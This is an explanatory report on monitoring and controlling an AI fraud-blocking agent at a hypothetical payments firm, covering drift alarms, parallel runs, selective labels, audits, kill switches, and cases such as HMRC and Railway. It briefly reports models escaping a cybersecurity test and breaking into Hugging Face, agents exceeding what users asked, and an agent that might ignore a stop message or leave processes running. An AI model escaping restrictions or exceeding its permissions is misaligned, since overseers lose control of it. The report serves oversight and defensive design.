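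The firm should also write down its list of groups before it looks at the data. If each of 200 groups has a 1% chance of looking unusual in a normal week, about two will look unusual in such a week. If an employee notices several blocked wine importers and only then defines wine importers as a group, the calculated false-alarm rate no longer applies. The employee can still test the suspicion on blocks from the following weeks.

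### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows that the block rate has changed. The cause could be a data error, a different mix of customers, a real wave of fraud, or a new version of the agent.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Recount the blocks and the group from the original systems | The recount gives a different number |
| Changed customer mix | Compare block rates within each kind of customer and alert | The rates within each kind have not changed |
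| Real fraud wave | Run the earlier version on the same cases | The earlier version blocks the same customers |
| New version of the agent | Run the earlier version on the same cases | The earlier version leaves most of them alone |

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* advises checking the data first, and the hospital results support this. Of 154 alarms that the English regulator investigated, hospitals found coding problems in half, and in 14% coding was the only problem. In 69%, they found care they could improve. This doesn't prove that the alarms identified the worst hospitals, because searching any hospital's records might reveal something to improve. At the payments firm, a fault in the customer database might label 5,000 ordinary customers as high-value. Ten of their normal weekly blocks would then appear in the wrong line, and the report would look almost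 the same as after the faulty update.

The customer mix could change if the firm signed up many travel agencies, whose irregular payments cause more alerts. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* explains that the hospital system allows for such differences by comparing each patient's outcome with their predicted risk. The payments firm could similarly estimate the chance of a block in each case from the customer's trade and the type of alert, then apply CUSUM to the difference between actual and expected blocks.

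To tell a fraud wave from a faulty version, the firm runs the earlier version in parallel. It receives the same cases as the new one, but the enforcement point only records its requests and doesn't carry them out. Suppose the agent handles 40 cases of high-value customers in the week after the update:

| Invented figures | Earlier version blocks | Earlier version does not block |
|---|---|---|
| New version blocks | 2 | 10 |
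| New version does not block | 0 | 28 |

If a fraud wave had caused the increase, the earlier version would have blocked most of the same 12 customers. Instead, the two versions disagree on ten cases, and the new one is stricter in all ten. If they were equally strict, all ten disagreements would go the same way only about once in 500 times. The update therefore caused the increase. The ten blocks may not be mistakes, however, because the new version might catch fraud that the old one missed.

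The earlier version must be unchanged in every part, including its tools and the model behind it. In the example, employees put the old parts back one at a time, and the extra blocks stop when they restore the old payment-comparison tool. That tool compared each payment with those of customers of similar size, but the new one compares it with the average of all customers, so almost every payment by a large company looks suspicious.

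*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that firms have to separate real deterioration from an agent's normal variation between runs. The payments firm can run the earlier version twice and count how often the two runs disagree. If they disagree in one case in 40, ten disagreements between the old and new versions are far too many to be random. The comparison works best for the agent's first decision in a case, because later decisions may depend on a customer's answers to the new version's questions, and the customer never receives the old version's questions.

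Even with a cautious rollout, the firm would still have needed the parallel run. If the new version had received only 5% of cases, it would have caused about one extra high-value block every two weeks, too few to trigger any alarm. In a parallel run, both versions can decide every case.

*AgentEval* (2026) reports similar changes from a pilot of its tool for checking agents' individual steps. A rewritten prompt made a customer-service agent worse at filling in the details for account look-ups, and the team restored the old prompt within hours. Another agent began to write worse database queries after its provider updated the model. In a third case, a change raised the average result by 2 percentage points but lowered results on long documents by 11 points, and only a separate test of unusual cases revealed the decline.

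### Research on drift and abnormal actions

Researchers have tried to detect faults in an agent's steps before they show up in business figures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to records of 2,823 agent runs. The monitor learns from healthy runs what each step normally looks like, including its text and tool calls, and adds up deviations from that norm. It caught 48% to 100% of the runs in which an agent repeated itself, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of those in which a tool returned the wrong document.

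In a direct comparison, this monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. A simple program that recalculated the agent's totals from the tool results caught 60%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Firms should use such checks where they can, but this program would have flagged none of the 12 blocks in the running example, because the agent accurately repeated a faulty tool's output.

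Dubey's monitor also needs new calibration for each model. When he calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. This is a serious drawback for a firm that wants to detect the effects of a model update, because the update makes the old calibration unreliable. The firm can still directly compare the number of blocked customers before and after the update.

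In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) also found that outcomes were the better signal. They had AI agents write programs for two arcade games, a survival game, a simulated computing service and a set of office apps, then changed the environment so that some programs failed. The programs' own checks missed at least half of the failures in four of the five settings. Where the program could observe its success, a one-line rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their normal number did much better. In the arcade games and the simulated service, it missed 7% to 9% of failures, with false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged runs. A general monitor that looked for any unusual change missed few failures there, but it also reacted to more than half of the harmless changes. In the office apps, the program couldn't observe whether its report was correct, and the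 general monitor missed 61% of failures. Wrongful blocks resemble the office-app failures, because the firm often doesn't learn that a block was wrong.

Other researchers train models to recognize abnormal sequences of actions. *OpenClawBench* (2026) compares a small model trained for this task with GPT-5.4, which received no such training. Both found about 81% of the abnormal runs. GPT-5.4 flagged 41.6% of all runs, although only 14.8% were abnormal. About seven in ten of its flags were wrong, compared with about one in three for the trained model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for runs in which an agent claims success but has failed. When it flagged 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of these cases, and half of its flags were false alarms. The best language model used as a judge found 13% when it flagged the same share of runs.

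Many published results would look worse in a business, where faults are rarer. In *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a detector does well on artificial data in which half of the runs are abnormal. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists other test sets where that share is about 40% to 50%. A hypothetical detector might find 90% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of normal cases. If half the cases were faulty, about 95% of its flags would be correct. At the payments firm, 8 of the week's 4,000 cases end in a wrongful block. The same detector would find about 7 of those blocks and raise about 200 false alarms.

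Apart from the pilot that *AgentEval* describes, these results come from benchmarks, games and simulations. None of them measures how well a detector finds wrongful decisions about a firm's live customers.

### Testing the alarm with artificial blocks

The firm can test its alarm by adding artificial blocks to past records. Health agencies test outbreak alarms this way. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to real daily counts from Seattle and compared six detection methods. Each method was set to raise alerts at the same rate, because otherwise the one that raised the most alerts would have seemed the best.

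The payments firm can test the alarm by first running it on an unaltered copy of last year's action records, counting any alarm that doesn't match a known incident as false. It then picks a random start date, adds an average of ten high-value blocks a week from that date, and records how many days pass before the alarm goes off. It repeats this 1,000 times with different dates, then does the same with two extra blocks a week, with a slow rise over three months, and with blocks on linked companies. If the blocks are independent, the results should be close to the calculated delays of 4 days for the large fault and 28 to 49 days for the doubling. If the unaltered records set off five false alarms instead of one, the blocks probably come in clusters or follow a seasonal pattern that was left out of the calculation.

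Such a test is worth the effort because methods differ greatly. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) reports false-positive rates from 0.7% to 59.9% for 21 methods tested on the same kind of simulated weekly data. As with a replayed rule, the firm should use records it has set aside to check any limits it adjusts.

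The firm should add the artificial blocks as complete action records, rather than increasing the daily count directly, so that the test also covers the steps before the calculation, such as looking up the customer's class and removing duplicates. If a software change has emptied the class field, for example, the alarm will not go off however many blocks the firm adds. The firm can also use artificial blocks for its monthly test alert by adding them to a copy of the current day's records, so that the drill covers every step from the record to the operator.

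## Finding out which blocks were wrong

The alarm and the parallel run showed that the update made the agent stricter with high-value customers, but not that the extra blocks were mistakes. To judge that, the firm has to find out what each blocked customer was doing, but the block removed the best evidence of this.

### What a block hides

A blocked customer can no longer trade, so the payment data never include a known outcome for the case, which researchers call a label. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the judge chose which defendants to release.

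The contraction method relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two employees of the payments firm receive similar cases, and one blocks 10% of customers while the other blocks 15%. The firm takes the lenient employee's cases and has the agent block more of them, riskiest first, until 15% are blocked. It then compares the remaining fraud with the fraud that the strict employee let through. The firm knows how the relevant cases turned out because the lenient employee released all the customers the agent chose from. The comparison shows whether the agent chooses its additional blocks well, but not whether the lenient employee's own blocks were wrong.

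D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same limit from work for a microlending company. If an officer had granted a loan that a model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted, there was no such record.

D'Amour explains a later method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for calculating how much such gaps matter. When a firm compares its live system with one that only makes recommendations, the uncertainty comes from the cases that the live system refused but the other would have accepted. In the parallel run, these are the ten high-value customers whom only the new version blocked. Given the payment data, anywhere from none to all ten of these blocks could have been wrong. A trial that randomly assigns cases to two live systems can narrow this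 range, because each system may release customers whom the other would have blocked.

Some organizations already assign cases almost at random in their ordinary work. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) corrected for the missing outcomes by using the way New York City assigns bail judges, and report that this made predictions more accurate.

Such corrections are weaker when the decision-maker knew something that nobody recorded, such as how a customer sounded on the phone. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to misleading evaluations, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers here. This is less of a problem with an AI agent than with a person, because the firm can store everything the agent received.

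However, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections also require every kind of case to have some chance of release. If the agent blocks every customer whose identity document doesn't match the company register, the firm has no released customers to learn from about businesses like the phone shop.

When past blocks are used as labels, a predictor's score measures its agreement with earlier decisions, which may themselves have been wrong. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find thieves among 308 couriers at a simulated delivery company. The company's risk engine had warned these couriers but never deactivated them. The model counted earlier couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. It then built a predictor that ranked a labelled thief above another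 courier about 93% of the time. The prompt had recommended this history as a guide, so the test doesn't show that the model would have chosen it unprompted.

One-sided evidence can also affect an agent that learns from its results. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on 16,140 past transactions, 5% of them fraudulent. With only the customer's recent history, GPT-5.4 blocked 8.6% of the transactions. When it also kept a written memory of lessons from past outcomes, it blocked 41%. Tan and colleagues attribute such results to lessons that were too broad. Missing evidence about wrong blocks would also lead an agent to block more transactions, but the test doesn't isolate that cause.

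### Appeals, samples and full review

In this invented example, the payments firm combines four sources of evidence. The first three concern the 410 blocks in the week after the update, and the fourth covers a separate period of 13 weeks. About 95 of 100 such samples would give a 95% interval that contains the true rate.

| Source | Cases examined | Found wrong | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
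| Appeals | 20 | 5 | At least 1.2% of all blocks | None, because customers choose whether to appeal |
| Random sample | 100 | 2 | 2% of all blocks | 0.2% to 7% |
| Review of every high-value block | 12 | 10 | 83% of high-value blocks | 52% to 98% |
| Random release | 52 | 8 | 15% of borderline blocks | 7% to 28% |

The five successful appeals give a minimum count of wrong blocks, since many wrongly blocked customers never appeal. Two of the five came from high-value customers, so eight of the ten wrongly blocked customers in that group had not appealed. This count rises as late appeals arrive. It can also be slightly too high, since a fraudster may win an appeal with a convincing forged invoice.

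A random sample doesn't depend on who complains, but a sample of 100 blocks would contain only about 3 of the 12 high-value ones. If it contained exactly three, and two of those were wrong but none of the other 97 were, the overall error rate would be 2%, which describes neither the high-value blocks nor the rest.

The firm gets a better total by estimating the two groups separately. It counts 10 wrong blocks among the high-value customers. For the other 398 blocks, it uses the 2% error rate from the previous quarter's random checks, assuming that the update did not change how the agent treats those customers. This adds about 8, for a total of about 18 wrong blocks out of 410, or 4.4%. The total is more than twice the sample's estimate but well within its interval.

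The firm can check some groups of blocks more often than others if it weights the results. Where it examines one block in four, each error it finds counts as four. It should not examine only the blocks that look odd. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with more suspicious claims given a higher chance of selection.

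The review covered all 12 high-value blocks, so it has no sampling error for those customers. The interval of 52% to 98% describes how often the faulty version would be wrong about similar customers in future. The two versions disagreed on ten of the 12 blocks. Nine of those ten were wrong, and the other had stopped a real fraud. Both versions made the remaining wrong block. If the firm had trusted the earlier version, it would have let the fraudster back in and left an honest customer locked out.

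A full review can still be biased. Employees may be too generous to customers who bring in 50,000 a year, especially if an account manager is asking for a quick answer. The people who judge these cases should therefore not be responsible for sales.

### What the reviewers should see

Automation bias is especially harmful when reviewers are measuring the agent's errors, because the more they defer to the agent, the fewer mistakes they find and the more accurate it appears. The firm should therefore hide the agent's conclusion and stated reason until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

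A reviewer who receives only blocked accounts still knows what the agent decided. The firm can mix in accounts that the agent released and ask the reviewer to decide on each one. It should also take payment histories from the original systems, because a reviewer who relied on the screen with the faulty comparison would repeat the mistake.

Reviewers should record separately whether the customer was honest and whether the evidence available at the time justified a block. The phone shop was honest, but its document did conflict with the company register. A block on the shop counts as wrongful, but it calls for fixing the register check rather than the agent's reasoning.

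Reviewers also make mistakes in both directions. Let m be the share of blocks they call wrong, r the share of truly wrong blocks they recognize, and f the share of justified blocks they mistakenly call wrong. The corrected error rate is

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

If reviewers call 2% of blocks wrong, recognize 70% of the wrong ones and never criticize a justified one, the true share of wrong blocks is about 2.9%. If they also call 1% of justified blocks wrong, the true share is about half that, 1.4%. The firm can use planted test cases to estimate how often reviewers recognize wrong blocks, but it would need to include hundreds of justified blocks to measure well how often reviewers call those wrong.

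### A review of 23,794 suspended claims

One of the best-documented real cases comes from HMRC, the UK tax authority, though it did not involve an AI agent. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened enquiries into 23,794 Child Benefit claimants because travel data suggested they had left the country. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, HMRC suspended payments at the start of an enquiry and asked claimants to prove they lived in the UK.

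HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee in a letter that staff had closed about 23,700 cases by 27 July 2026. About 14,400 of the claimants, or 61%, were eligible. Complaints would have given little sign of this. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC said it had received few complaints about its Child Benefit checks, and that only 51 people had received compensation by April 2026. But HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls from the affected claimants.

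The rate was much worse in Northern Ireland than overall. HMRC sent enquiries to 826 people there, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land through the Republic of Ireland could appear never to have returned. These 826 people made up 3.5% of the enquiries, so a random sample of 100 would have contained only three or four of them.

Early results were misleading too. The share of closed cases that HMRC had found ineligible changed as it worked through them:

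| End of month | Cases closed | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 23,700 | 39% |

A likely reason is that eligible people could clear themselves quickly, by phone or through their employment records, while HMRC needed longer to decide that somebody was ineligible. The same caution applies to the improved checks that began in March 2026. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first round. But HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries, so the share could still change considerably.

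The 61% figure also depends on the standard of proof. The National Audit Office thinks that accepting confirmation by phone probably made it easier for claimants to pass, so some of the claimants HMRC cleared may not have been eligible. The review still reveals far more than the complaints did.

### Releasing some suspects on purpose

A firm can directly observe what a suspected customer does next only if it releases the customer from the block. In the invented firm, about 40 ordinary customers a week barely meet the conditions for a block. A program releases one in ten of them at random, or 52 over 13 weeks. Reviewers first judge each case themselves and call 3 of the 52 blocks wrong. Eight weeks after the last release, 44 of the customers have committed fraud and 8 have not.

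If all eight are honest, the reviewers missed at least five of them. Scaled up to 40 borderline blocks a week, this would raise the firm's estimate of wrong blocks from 8 to about 12. The true number may be lower, because some of the eight may be fraudsters who have given up or are still waiting.

The firm caps total payments from each released account at 100 and refunds any victim, so the 44 frauds cost it at most 4,400. Its ordinary releases already lead to about 20,000 in fraud a week. Blocking the eight honest customers would have lost it about 1,200 in revenue, so the experiment is affordable but doesn't pay for itself directly.

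The harder question is whether the firm may expose other people to a suspected fraudster to measure its own errors. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on fraud in online shopping, notes that a false block harms a legitimate buyer, while missed fraud harms sellers and the platform. An experiment that lets suspected fraudsters through therefore benefits legitimate buyers but puts sellers and the platform at risk. A refund returns a victim's money but doesn't make up for the time and worry.

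But wrongful blocks also harm people who never agreed to them, and a firm that never tests its blocks may repeat the same mistake for years. That is a good reason to release a blocked case as a test when the possible harm is small and repairable and reviewers can't settle the case from the file. It doesn't justify a release when the person appears to be using a stolen identity, when there is an identifiable victim, or when the person is taking money from someone vulnerable. Anti-money-laundering law may also forbid some releases.

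A responsible experiment therefore needs a named manager who approves it, a limit on each account, and a total loss at which it stops. Reviewers should remove unsuitable cases before the random draw. Removing them afterwards will make the released group look safer than the group it is meant to represent. High-value customers don't belong in the experiment, because the firm can afford to investigate each of them and a release could cost much more.

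Tan and colleagues estimate the effect of releasing blocked transactions without running an experiment. Their agent gives each transaction a risk level from 1 to 5 and blocks levels 4 and 5. A second process may propose releasing some transactions at level 4, but never at level 5. It uses similar transactions at level 3, which went through and have known outcomes, to estimate how many of the proposed releases are honest. A release rule takes effect only if a cautious estimate of the share of fraud among the released transactions is below the usual share among the agent's blocks. This method exposes nobody to extra fraud while the process makes its estimate, but it assumes that level 4 resembles level 3. The payments firm could test that assumption by releasing a few transactions at random.

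### How long the evidence stays useful

An error rate from last quarter may not describe the agent that is running today. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes letting a system act alone only while recent random audits support it. In simplified form, the condition is

U + L × a ≤ limit

where U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, a is the average age of the evidence, and L is the most by which the error rate could rise in each period. (This L is separate from the loss in the rule for approval gates.)

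The invented firm's quarterly check found that 13 of 650 blocks were wrong, which gives an upper estimate of 3.4% for the agent's error rate. The evidence is 6.5 weeks old on average, and the error limit for ordinary customers is 5.7%. The agent may therefore continue to block these customers on its own if its error rate rises by no more than about 0.35 percentage points a week.

The firm can't get L from the data. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee a limit on today's errors without some assumption about how fast things change. An assumption of gradual change also fails when the firm installs a new version, as the ten wrong high-value blocks show. After an update, the firm has to start collecting evidence again.

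Deng tested a stricter version of this condition with simulated audits on three sets of financial data. With no allowance for change, the system could decide 67% to 84% of cases automatically, while people had to review 24% to 46%. The shares overlap because people also audit some automatic decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many used up the staff time that automation was meant to save. The results are probably optimistic for the payments firm, because a simulated audit eventually reveals whether a transaction was fraudulent, while an audit of a real block usually produces only a reviewer's opinion.

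### How often honest customers are turned away

Good figures on wrongly blocked payment accounts are scarce. Most published numbers are about individual card payments, and many come from companies that sell fraud prevention.

*Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, by the market research company Javelin Strategy & Research, estimates that in 2017 about 1 in 15 consumers had a legitimate payment declined on suspicion of fraud. PYMNTS's *Perceptions Of Credit Card Frictions Critical For Merchants* reports that 13.5% of online shoppers surveyed during the COVID-19 pandemic had had a payment declined in the previous three months. That percentage includes justified declines as well as wrongful ones, so the two figures can't show a trend.

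Vendors cite widely differing estimates of the cost of false declines, even when the estimates come from the same research firm. In a press release, the payment technology company BPC (2026) cites a Datos Insights forecast that false declines will cost the payments industry 297 billion dollars by 2029. Eftsure's *What are false declines?* cites a cost to businesses of 443 billion dollars a year, which Datos Insights published under its earlier name, Aite-Novarica. Neither figure is a sound basis for a company's own budget.

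There is some evidence that customers leave. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) claims that people who have a card declined more than three times are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Visa was promoting better risk technology, and the declines may not explain the whole difference. A customer who is short of money might have several payments declined and also stop using the card. An account block is also much more disruptive than a declined payment.

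The payments firm can measure departures itself. Suppose 22 (34%) of the 65 customers whose blocks it reversed on appeal in the previous quarter made no payment in the following 90 days, compared with 5% of similar customers who were never blocked. The difference of 29 percentage points is an estimate of the share who left because of the block. It probably understates the loss among all wrongly blocked customers, because customers who appeal are more likely to want to stay.

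### Customers who use their own AI agents

Honest customers may now look like fraudsters because software is acting for them. If the wine importer's purchasing agent pays 30 suppliers in one minute at three in the morning, the payments firm's agent might classify the account as hijacked.

FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* explains that many fraud models assume a person is making the payment. Speed used to be a useful warning sign because a person can't start hundreds of transactions within seconds, but an authorized agent can do so legitimately. FICO adds that there is no baseline yet for normal agent behaviour. The company sells fraud detection software, so it has an interest in presenting existing systems as inadequate, but its point about speed is sound.

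In *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention*, Rolfe reports a similar warning from Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes. If a shop declines a genuine purchase by a customer's agent, there is no disputed payment to investigate. Chargebacks911 recommends recording what the customer allowed the agent to do, within what limits, and whether the purchase matched. Neither source includes a measure of how often these mistakes happen. The payments firm could record which customers use agents, treat them as a separate group in its random checks, and ask them to confirm unusual payments before it blocks anything.

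### US banks that block outside agents

In October 2026, news organizations reported that several large US banks were blocking customers' AI agents from accessing their accounts. According to Gulf News, some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, and some agents had reportedly tried to do more than their users had asked. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents although it said it had not seen rogue agents on its systems. Citi did not let agents log in or make transactions directly, but allowed approved services to read account data.

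The brokerage Charles Schwab took similar measures. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents* quotes Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, as saying that he receives "a report every day" on how often the company has had to block an agent, and that the number is small. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* instead describes a weekly report, with ten to twenty blocks a week for major agents, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* says Schwab blocked Meta's Muse alone dozens of times a week.

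Schwab intended to stop the agents whether or not the customer was honest, so these figures do not measure wrongful blocks. It wanted control over how people log in, and Wurster also asked who would be liable if an agent made a mistake. The policy may inconvenience customers who gave their agents permission, but a refused login is not evidence that Schwab mistook the customer for a fraudster.

A bank can still block a person it has mistaken for an agent. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, banks may struggle to tell the two apart when an agent uses the customer's own password. A payments firm that also blocks agents should report these refusals separately from account blocks and check a random sample of them for customers who typed the password themselves.

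## Stopping the agent and restoring blocked customers

By Sunday evening, the hypothetical payments firm's agent had blocked 12 high-value customers in a week, 10 of them wrongly. The cumulative-sum alarm went off on Thursday, after seven blocks, but the firm left the agent running while it looked for the cause. If the operator had stopped the agent from blocking high-value customers that evening, the last five blocks would not have happened. Five in six of these blocks were wrong and each wrongful block cost 15,000, so the wait cost about 62,500.

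A firm can stop an action before it knows why the alarm went off. But it has to decide how much of the agent's work to stop, because the rest protects people from fraud.

### How much to stop

| Step | What stops | What continues | Who may order it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one action for one group | Blocks on high-value customers | Everything else, including holds on their payments | The operator on duty | The manager of account reviews |
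| Suspend one action for everyone | All blocks | Holds, releases and requests for documents | The operator, or the circuit breaker | The manager of account reviews |
| Return to the earlier version | The new version | All the agent's work | The manager of account reviews | The same manager, after new tests |
| Stop the agent | All the agent's work | Whatever people and fixed rules can handle | The operator, in an emergency | The manager and the head of operations together |

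On Thursday, the narrowest step would have been enough, with the agent still holding suspicious payments and an employee deciding on each block. A wider stop makes sense if the firm can't tell which action is at fault, and a complete stop if the agent is using someone else's login or its actions are missing from the records. Under the rules in the table, stopping is easier than restarting because an unnecessary stop at night usually does less harm than a restart by someone who hasn't understood the fault.

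To return to the earlier version, the firm has to restore the old prompt, tools, rules and model together, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. A rollback can also make things worse, as when Knight Capital increased its losses by removing new code from servers that were working correctly. The payments firm faces less risk because the earlier version has already handled the week's cases in the parallel run. The firm can switch back on Monday, leave the two real fraudsters blocked, and keep the approval requirement for high-value customers.

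### What a kill switch has to cut

A kill switch stops an agent at once and cuts its access to other systems. A message telling the agent to stop isn't a kill switch, because the model might continue anyway. The switch should make the enforcement point refuse every request from the agent's identity. The firm then cancels the agent's credentials, ends the program that runs it, and looks for anything the agent started that can run without it, such as a scheduled task or another agent. This search is short for the payments firm's agent, which has only a few named tools, but a coding agent may have left several programs running.

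Stopping the agent suddenly can also leave customers stuck. Suppose the agent has held a florist's payment, and the operator presses the switch before the agent asks for the invoice. The payment then stays on hold because nobody asks the florist for the invoice. An employee can find such cases by searching the action records for holds with no later request or release, and should work through them the same day.

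### The harm of stopping

The agent handles about 570 cases a day. If it stops, each suspicious payment either goes through or waits for a person.

If the payments go through, about 56 customers a day whom the agent would rightly have blocked can keep trading. If each takes 100 before somebody notices, the firm or its customers lose 5,600 a day. If the firm holds the payments instead, about 510 customers a day whom the agent would not have blocked also have to wait. At 15 minutes per case, clearing the queue would take about 18 employees on eight-hour shifts.

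Wrongly blocking high-value customers costs about 21,400 a day under the faulty version, so on these invented figures even stopping the agent completely is better than doing nothing. Suspending only the blocks on high-value customers avoids the same loss and keeps nearly all the fraud checks running.

The firm needs to prepare a fallback before it has to stop the agent completely. Fixed rules could let small payments to regular recipients through and hold large payments to new ones, while employees handle cases involving wages first. The firm could rehearse this for two hours every quarter, on an ordinary working day. It would learn how fast the queue grows, whether the credentials stop working, and whether employees who haven't decided a case alone for a year still know how. When the agent restarts, it should work through the queue gradually, because a rush of old cases could use up the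 daily cap on blocks before any new case arrives.

### What US banks were doing in November 2026

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized banks were restricting their own agents as well as blocking outsiders' agents. They were reacting to an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped the restrictions of a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no bank had suffered such an incident.

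The story, which Hindustan Times also carried, relies on unnamed sources, and the number behind each claim varies.

| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | 4 |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it created | 4 |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | 4 |
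| Separating passwords, activity records and security controls from agents | 3 |
| Keeping test environments apart from daily banking systems | 2 |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | 1 |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 |
| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | 1 |

A bank that is reviewing a kill switch may not have one that works, and the story doesn't give the number of banks that had taken each measure. The limits on time and workload are attractive because they take effect even if nobody notices a fault. An agent that has to stop after an hour can do at most an hour's damage before a person or a program decides whether to restart it. After the stop, investigators need separate records to reconstruct what the agent did and which systems it affected.

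### The suspension of Railway

Google Cloud's suspension of Railway in May 2026 shows how long recovery can take after a firm has reversed its mistake. Railway runs other companies' software on its own and rented computers. It has over three million users and is a large Google Cloud customer. Railway says it spends about $2 million a month there (The Stack, 2026), which fits the eight-figure yearly sum in Sharwood's *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (2026).

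On 19 May, an automated action by Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account. In Railway's *Incident Report* (2026), Khanduri and De Arkland call the suspension incorrect and say that the action extended to many accounts. Their timeline, in UTC, includes these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures and alerts the staff on call |
| 22:19 | Staff find that Google has suspended the account |
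| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the computers are off and the disks unreachable |
| 22:35 | Software on computers outside Google starts to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
| 01:30 | The rented computers begin to recover |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and login work |
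| 06:14 | Services are back, and Railway moves to monitoring them |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

Google restored access seven minutes after Railway filed its ticket, but the outage lasted nearly eight more hours. The suspension had taken down disks, computers and network connections, and each needed its own recovery. The computers could not do useful work without disks, and customers could not reach them without the network. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting to hear whether the network delay was Google's fault.

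Railway's own design spread the failure. Some customers' software ran on Amazon's computers and Railway's own, which kept working. But the machines that direct visitors to the right computer got their directions from a system hosted at Google. When their stored copies of these directions expired, visitors could no longer reach software that was still running. Railway took responsibility for this design and said it would remove the dependency, spread its database across other providers and keep Google only as a backup.

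The recovery caused further problems. Railway had to pause new software installations and then release the queue slowly. Its systems also sent so many repeated requests to GitHub, where developers store their code, that GitHub began limiting them, which stopped some users from logging in. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reports that users could not reach their backups during the outage, and quotes a business customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

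The suspension's start time is uncertain. The incident report puts it at 22:20, ten minutes after the first alert and a minute after staff identified the cause. A Railway engineer, Angelo Saraceno, told Sharwood that the company noticed a problem at around 22:00. He also said that Google's support team took an hour to engage. That is hard to reconcile with access being restored at 22:29, unless he meant help with the rest of the recovery.

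Google confirmed the suspension but, according to InfoQ, issued no public statement about the reason. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports, without naming its source, that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users beforehand. Railway says that Google contacted no individual customers before it acted. Even if TechRadar's account is right, it does not explain why Google suspended Railway.

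None of these sources shows that an AI agent made the decision. The "automated action" could have come from a fixed rule or a statistical score. The case is still relevant to firms that use agents, because a wrongly suspended customer has the same problem whatever type of software triggered the suspension.

### Google's promise of 2018

Google had promised safeguards against such mistakes almost eight years earlier. In June 2018, an anonymous customer wrote that Google had shut down a system that monitored wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries. Google responded on 18 July with *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* (2018) reported that day that the company would no longer automatically suspend established customers with offline payment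 over suspected fraud.

The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) reports that the exemption was for established customers who complied with Google's policies and used offline billing. Those with online billing would get a notice and five days to fix the problem. For other customers, a second person would review a suspension before it took effect.

It is unclear whether Google broke this promise to Railway. Railway was an established customer, but the reports don't include how it paid. The 2018 exemption covered only fraud, and Google may instead have suspected a breach of its usage rules. Google may also have changed the policy since 2018. In late November 2026, Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* did not mention the exemption and said that Google may suspend billing accounts for suspected fraud, but the exemption could have remained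 in another document or in individual contracts.

### Finding everyone affected

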